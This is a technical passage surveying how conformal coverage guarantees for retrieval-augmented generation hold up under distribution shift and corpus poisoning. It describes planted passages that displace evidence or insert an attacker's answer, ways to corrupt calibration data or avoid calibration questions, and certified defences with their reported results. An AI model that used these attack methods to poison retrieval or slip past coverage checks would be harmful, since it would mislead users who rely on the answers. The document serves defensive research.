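To handle gradual change, Barber and colleagues give recent examples more weight when they compute the threshold. The newest example has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on. If the distribution moves by at most ε per question, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If it changes suddenly and the developer then labels k new questions, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.95, 60 new questions reduce this bound to 4.6 percentage points. However, the weights then add up to at most 19 regardless of the number of old questions, so no target above 95% has a finite threshold. On Australian electricity data with a 90% target, weighting with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

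### Evidence sets on FEVER

Jenkins and Cardei found their largest shortfall, 12.7 percentage points, when they moved from VitaminC to the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They calibrated the thresholds on 1,500 FEVER claims and tested on 1,500 other FEVER claims, although they call this a distribution shift.

| Target | Support coverage | Support, separate thresholds by group | Refutation coverage |
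|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 74.7% | 78.5% | 67.3% |

The first run took claims in the dataset's own order. Over five shuffled draws at the 90% target, support coverage averaged 88.6%, but refutation coverage averaged only 83.6%. A single run varies by about 2 points by chance, too little to explain the refutation result. A random split of one pool of claims would meet the target on average, so the calibration and test claims probably differed. Perhaps they came from separate parts of FEVER whose refuted claims are not alike.

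After seeing the shortfall, Jenkins and Cardei grouped the claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page's name and gave each letter with at least 30 calibration claims its own support threshold. This recovered part of the lost coverage, but some of the gain may come from rounding. With 30 claims, a 95% target gives 96.8% coverage on average, even if the letters do not differ. Jenkins and Cardei did not recalibrate the refutation side this way.

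They also tested shift more directly by applying each dataset's threshold to the other dataset. At a 90% target, the VitaminC threshold gave 93.5% support coverage on FEVER, while the FEVER threshold gave only 77.9% on VitaminC. The VitaminC threshold accepts any passage whose support probability is at least 0.082, while the FEVER threshold requires 0.595. A shift can therefore raise or lower coverage, and the developer needs labels from the new source to find out which.

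### Planted passages in a union of answer sets

Unlike an ordinary shift, an attacker can choose which questions to affect. The effect on the guarantee depends on whether the attacker poisons the corpus after calibration, poisons it before calibration, or corrupts the calibration data.

Take a corpus poisoned after calibration, and a pipeline like TRAQ that builds a separate answer set for each passage. Like an irrelevant passage, a planted one changes neither the thresholds nor the gold passage's score and answer set. Planted passages can therefore remove the gold passage from the retrieval set only by pushing it out of the top K. Call this Failure C. Together with the earlier Failures A (the threshold drops the gold passage) and B (its answer set has no correct answer), the union bound gives

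P(the aggregated set contains no correct answer) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) ≤ α + P(C).

The argument holds only if the retriever scores each passage independently of the rest of the corpus. Embedding similarity meets this condition, but BM25 does not quite, because its word weights depend on how common each word is in the corpus.

To displace a gold passage at rank r, the attacker needs K − r + 1 planted passages that score higher. In a pool of 20, that means 18 for a gold passage at rank 3 but only one at rank 20. If the attacker can plant at most M passages per question, the developer can prevent displacement by enlarging the pool from K to K + M. For M = 5, this may require 150 more generated responses per question.

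An attack can still work when coverage is preserved. Suppose a planted passage claims that Humphrey Bogart starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*. The passage scores above the threshold of 70, and the generator names Bogart in 28 of its 30 responses. The final set grows from seven names to eight. It still contains James Mason, so it counts as a success for coverage, but Bogart appears in more responses than Mason, who appears in 21. A program that displayed only the most frequent answer would therefore show Bogart.

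Planted passages can also reduce coverage that was never guaranteed, by displacing passages that would have led the generator to the right answer.

### How often planted passages displace the evidence

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured displacement on SciFact and on NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts. For each query, they added five documents written to resemble it, equal to about 0.1% of the corpus. The table gives the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten, before and after this addition. LSA is an older embedding method, and the hybrid retriever combines the LSA and BM25 rankings.

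| Retriever | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 80.0% → 74.0% | 67.8% → 61.9% |
| LSA | 45.3% → 36.7% | 56.3% → 49.8% |
| Hybrid | 66.3% → 54.7% | 62.2% → 55.1% |

With the hybrid retriever on SciFact, the share of queries with evidence fell by 17.5% of its original value. If an attacker targeted every question and a TRAQ-style pipeline lost its gold passages at that rate, its 90% guarantee would drop to 72.5%. If the attacker targeted 1% of questions, the guarantee would drop by only about 0.2 points. A pool of 20 passages should also lose fewer gold passages than a top ten.

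Getting a planted document retrieved was much easier than displacing the evidence. At least one planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact query, but most queries that had evidence kept it.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that answers questions about building rules. With one planted passage, all 225 answers from the poisoned system cited it. Increasing the number of planted passages from one to five raised their share of the references from about 22% to 42%, but clean references also increased, from about 3.5 to 7 per answer. Because the planted passages were added to the clean evidence instead of replacing it, a union of answer sets would usually preserve coverage but also include the attacker's answer.

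### Passages read together in one prompt

If the generator reads all the passages at once, a planted passage can remove the correct answer from the set without displacing any evidence. Suppose adding the claim about Bogart to the prompt reduces the number of responses naming James Mason from 21 in 30 to 2. With a threshold of 3 responses, the set then excludes James Mason even though the gold passage is still in the prompt.

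Let ε be the fraction of questions for which the attack removes a correct answer that the set would otherwise contain. Every miss under attack is either one of these or a miss that would have happened anyway, so

coverage under attack ≥ 1 − α − ε.

Since ε cannot exceed the share of questions attacked, an attack on 2% of questions leaves at least 88% coverage for a 90% target. The developer could restore average coverage to 90% by calibrating for 92%, which moves the threshold from the 271st to the 277th smallest score. But the extra coverage may go entirely to questions nobody attacked, and the attacked questions could still have no coverage.

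In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted one passage among ten to measure how easily it could change the answer to a combined prompt. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with three kinds of attack on three datasets. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's answer to between 24% and 65% of questions, and average accuracy fell from 76% to 49%. Answer sets might lose fewer correct answers, because a correct answer can still appear among the less frequent responses. These are also small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

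### A corpus poisoned before calibration

If the corpus already contains planted passages during calibration, the guarantee can still hold. Suppose the passages remove every correct response for 4% of questions, chosen without regard to which ones the developer will use for calibration. About 12 of 300 calibration questions then have infinite scores. That leaves only 17 of the 29 permitted misses for other questions, so the threshold loosens and the sets grow, but coverage stays at 90%.

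The threshold does not adjust for poisoning when the attacker targets questions outside the calibration set. For example, an attacker who wants to change the answer about one medicine is unlikely to affect any of 300 randomly chosen calibration questions. In that case the 1 − α − ε bound applies, as it does to poisoning after calibration. Calibrating on a public benchmark makes the attack easier, because the attacker can look up which questions to avoid.

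Poisoned passages can also corrupt the calibration labels. If an annotator relies on a planted passage to decide which answer is correct, calibration treats the attacker's answer as correct. The pipeline can then meet its 90% target by including false answers.

### Corrupted calibration scores

An attacker with access to the calibration data can change the threshold for every question. Suppose the attacker alters m of the n scores. Replacing high scores with low ones makes the threshold too strict, and raising it by m ranks, from k to k + m, corrects this.

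The proof is by counting. At least k + m scores in the corrupted set are at or below the new threshold, and the attacker altered at most m of them, so at least k are original. The new threshold is therefore no lower than the kth smallest original score, and coverage is at least 1 − α whichever scores the attacker chose.

For 300 questions and m = 6, the threshold moves from the 271st to the 277th smallest score. The cost depends on what the attacker actually does:

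| Threshold | Attack | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 271st score | None | 90.0% |
| 271st score | Six high scores made low | 88.0% or more |
| 277th score | None | 92.0% |
| 277th score | Six high scores made low | 90.0% or more |
| 277th score | Six low scores made high | Up to 94.0% |

In the last case, the attacker enlarges the sets instead of causing misses. The repair works for at most 29 corrupted scores, because a 30th would require rank 301.

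In TRAQ, one corrupted question can alter both a passage score and an answer score, so both thresholds must rise. With equal error budgets and m = 6, they rise from the 286th to the 292nd smallest score. The PAC version uses exactly these ranks, so the published set sizes show how much the protection would enlarge the answer sets. With GPT-3.5 at a 90% target, the average set would grow from 12.2 to 23.6 answers on Natural Questions and from 5.8 to 7.8 on TriviaQA. The limit also falls to 14 corrupted questions.

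Random errors in the calibration scores raise the miss rate less than errors chosen by an attacker. Barber and colleagues consider calibration examples that each have a probability ε of coming from some other, arbitrary distribution. If the examples are independent, the miss rate is at most α/(1 − ε). With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, this bound is 10.2%, compared with 12.0% when an attacker picks which six of the 300 scores to alter. Random errors mostly affect scores that were already below the threshold, and lowering those scores has little effect on the threshold.

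### Voting over parts of the calibration set

In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) protect individual prediction sets by voting. They divide the calibration data into parts, build one prediction set from each part, and keep a class only if enough sets contain it. A corrupted example can change only one part. With 22 parts and a 90% target, their rule requires 18 votes, so a class that appears in all 22 sets stays even if four corrupted examples each remove a vote.

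They tested this on small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 calibration images. With up to four corrupted examples, over 93% of the prediction sets were safe from an attacker trying to remove a class. With up to 15, over 87% were safe from an attacker trying to add one. Coverage on clean data was 90.2%.

The proof of that coverage has a gap because it treats the 22 votes as independent. All the votes concern the same image, so an unusual image can lose many of them together. If each part had 49 examples and exactly 90% coverage, the vote would cover only about 87%. In the experiment, rounding probably gave each part more than 90%, which would have made up the difference. A developer could avoid the problem by setting a higher target for each part.

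In a RAG pipeline, the parts would all use the same responses and scores, so the vote reduces to a single threshold, the fifth strictest of the 22. Raising the rank by m is simpler and also ensures that no individual set loses an answer that the uncorrupted threshold would have kept. With only 300 questions, each of the 22 parts would have 13 or 14 questions, so its threshold would be its largest score.

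An attacker might instead poison the data used to train the retriever or generator. Scholten and Günnemann point out that this does not break coverage as long as exchangeability holds, because calibration uses the finished model. The poisoning can still make the sets much larger, and it can break exchangeability if the attacker knows the calibration examples and makes the model do unusually well on them.

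### Defences with certificates

Other defences aim to protect the answer to each question against every attack of a stated size. RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the generator answer from each group, and combines the answers. A few planted passages can then affect only a few of the group answers.

In a simple vote among ten passages, suppose James Mason has seven votes and the runner-up has two. Each planted passage can displace one of Mason's votes and add one for the runner-up. Two planted passages can reduce the lead to five against four, and three can reverse it. The pipeline can therefore certify that two planted passages will not change the answer. This does not guarantee that the answer is correct, and the pipeline would also certify a wrong answer if seven clean passages repeated the same error.

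Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that such methods need many gold passages, each sufficient to answer the question, and a separate run of the language model for each passage. TRAQ also runs the model separately for each passage, but it needs only one gold passage. Its union keeps answers that only one passage supports, so both the correct answer and the attacker's can survive. A vote can exclude the attacker's answer, but it also excludes a correct answer that only one passage contains.

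An intermediate rule would keep an answer only if it appears in the answer sets of at least M + 1 passages. An attacker with M planted passages could then add only answers that some other passage also supports. With M = 1, only James Mason and Judy Garland remain of the seven names in the clean *A Star Is Born* example. The developer would need a new calibration for this rule, because TRAQ's proof relies only on the gold passage.

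Quan and colleagues' method, RAGSentinel, removes suspicious passages before the generator reads them. It adds each passage to the question in turn and measures how this changes the internal state of a separate encoder model. It then subtracts the change common to all the passages, finds the centre of what remains, and removes passages far from that centre. The proof that only clean passages survive requires that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned, that clean passages lie close together, and that poisoned ones lie well away from them. A developer cannot check the last two conditions without knowing which passages are poisoned.

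The table shows their results with one planted passage in every ten, averaged over the three models, the three datasets and, where there was an attack, the three kinds of attack.

| Pipeline | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76% | 49% | 43% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 67% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 66% | 6% |

RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer less than half as often as RobustRAG, but was no more accurate under attack. Both defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. When five of the ten passages were planted, which violates the assumption that most passages are clean, RAGSentinel's accuracy on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B fell to 31%.

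An attacker can try to create such a majority with passages that agree. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tests three coordinated passages that compete for five places in the prompt. Its proposed filter intervened on 92% of poisoned queries but also on 90% of benign ones, and removed about half of the passages on average. Adding this filter after calibration would therefore change nearly every prompt, so the developer would need to calibrate again.

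*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines embeddings of different groups of passages and certifies how far planted passages can move the combined embedding. When 20% of the retrieved passages were poisoned on the MS-MARCO question set, Vicuna-7B answered 68% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. The certificate bounds a distance between embeddings, so it does not directly guarantee that the written answer stays the same.

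Low measured attack rates are weaker evidence than a certificate. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) removes the passage whose absence most changes the generator's answer or reduces its uncertainty. No attack succeeded in any completed test of this filter on Natural Questions. However, the attacks were fairly weak. With 10% poisoning, a specially trained retriever alone had already cut their success rate to 7.2%. The researchers acknowledge that their synthetic passages may understate real attacks.

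### Certificates and coverage together

A certificate covers the worst attack on one question but doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Conformal coverage concerns correctness, but only on average across questions, so a pipeline could keep 90% coverage while an attacker controlled every answer about one medicine.

A developer could combine the two by calibrating on votes. Suppose the generator gives one answer for each of ten passages, and calibration on a clean corpus sets a threshold of four votes. One planted passage can take at most one vote from the correct answer. If the pipeline keeps every answer with at least three votes, it still keeps a correct answer that would have had four, so coverage stays at 90% or more even if the attacker plants one passage for every question. The attacker's own answer also needs three votes, so one planted passage is not enough to get it kept.

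If there are M planted passages and the clean threshold is T votes, the lowered threshold is T − M. This threshold excludes answers that only planted passages support if T − M is greater than M, which means T must exceed 2M. Many RAG questions have only one gold passage, so T may be 1 or 2, too low to protect against even one planted passage. Even when T is high enough, the lower threshold will admit more wrong answers from clean passages.

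No one appears to have published a test of conformal answer sets on a poisoned corpus. In the closest experiment, Chen and colleagues inserted false claims directly into generated answers, which bypasses retrieval. The defences above were tested on single answers or on retrieval alone, and Scholten and Günnemann's voting method was tested only on images. A useful test would measure how often the sets contain the correct answer and how often they contain the attacker's, because the first rate can stay at 90% while the second rises from zero to nearly 100%.
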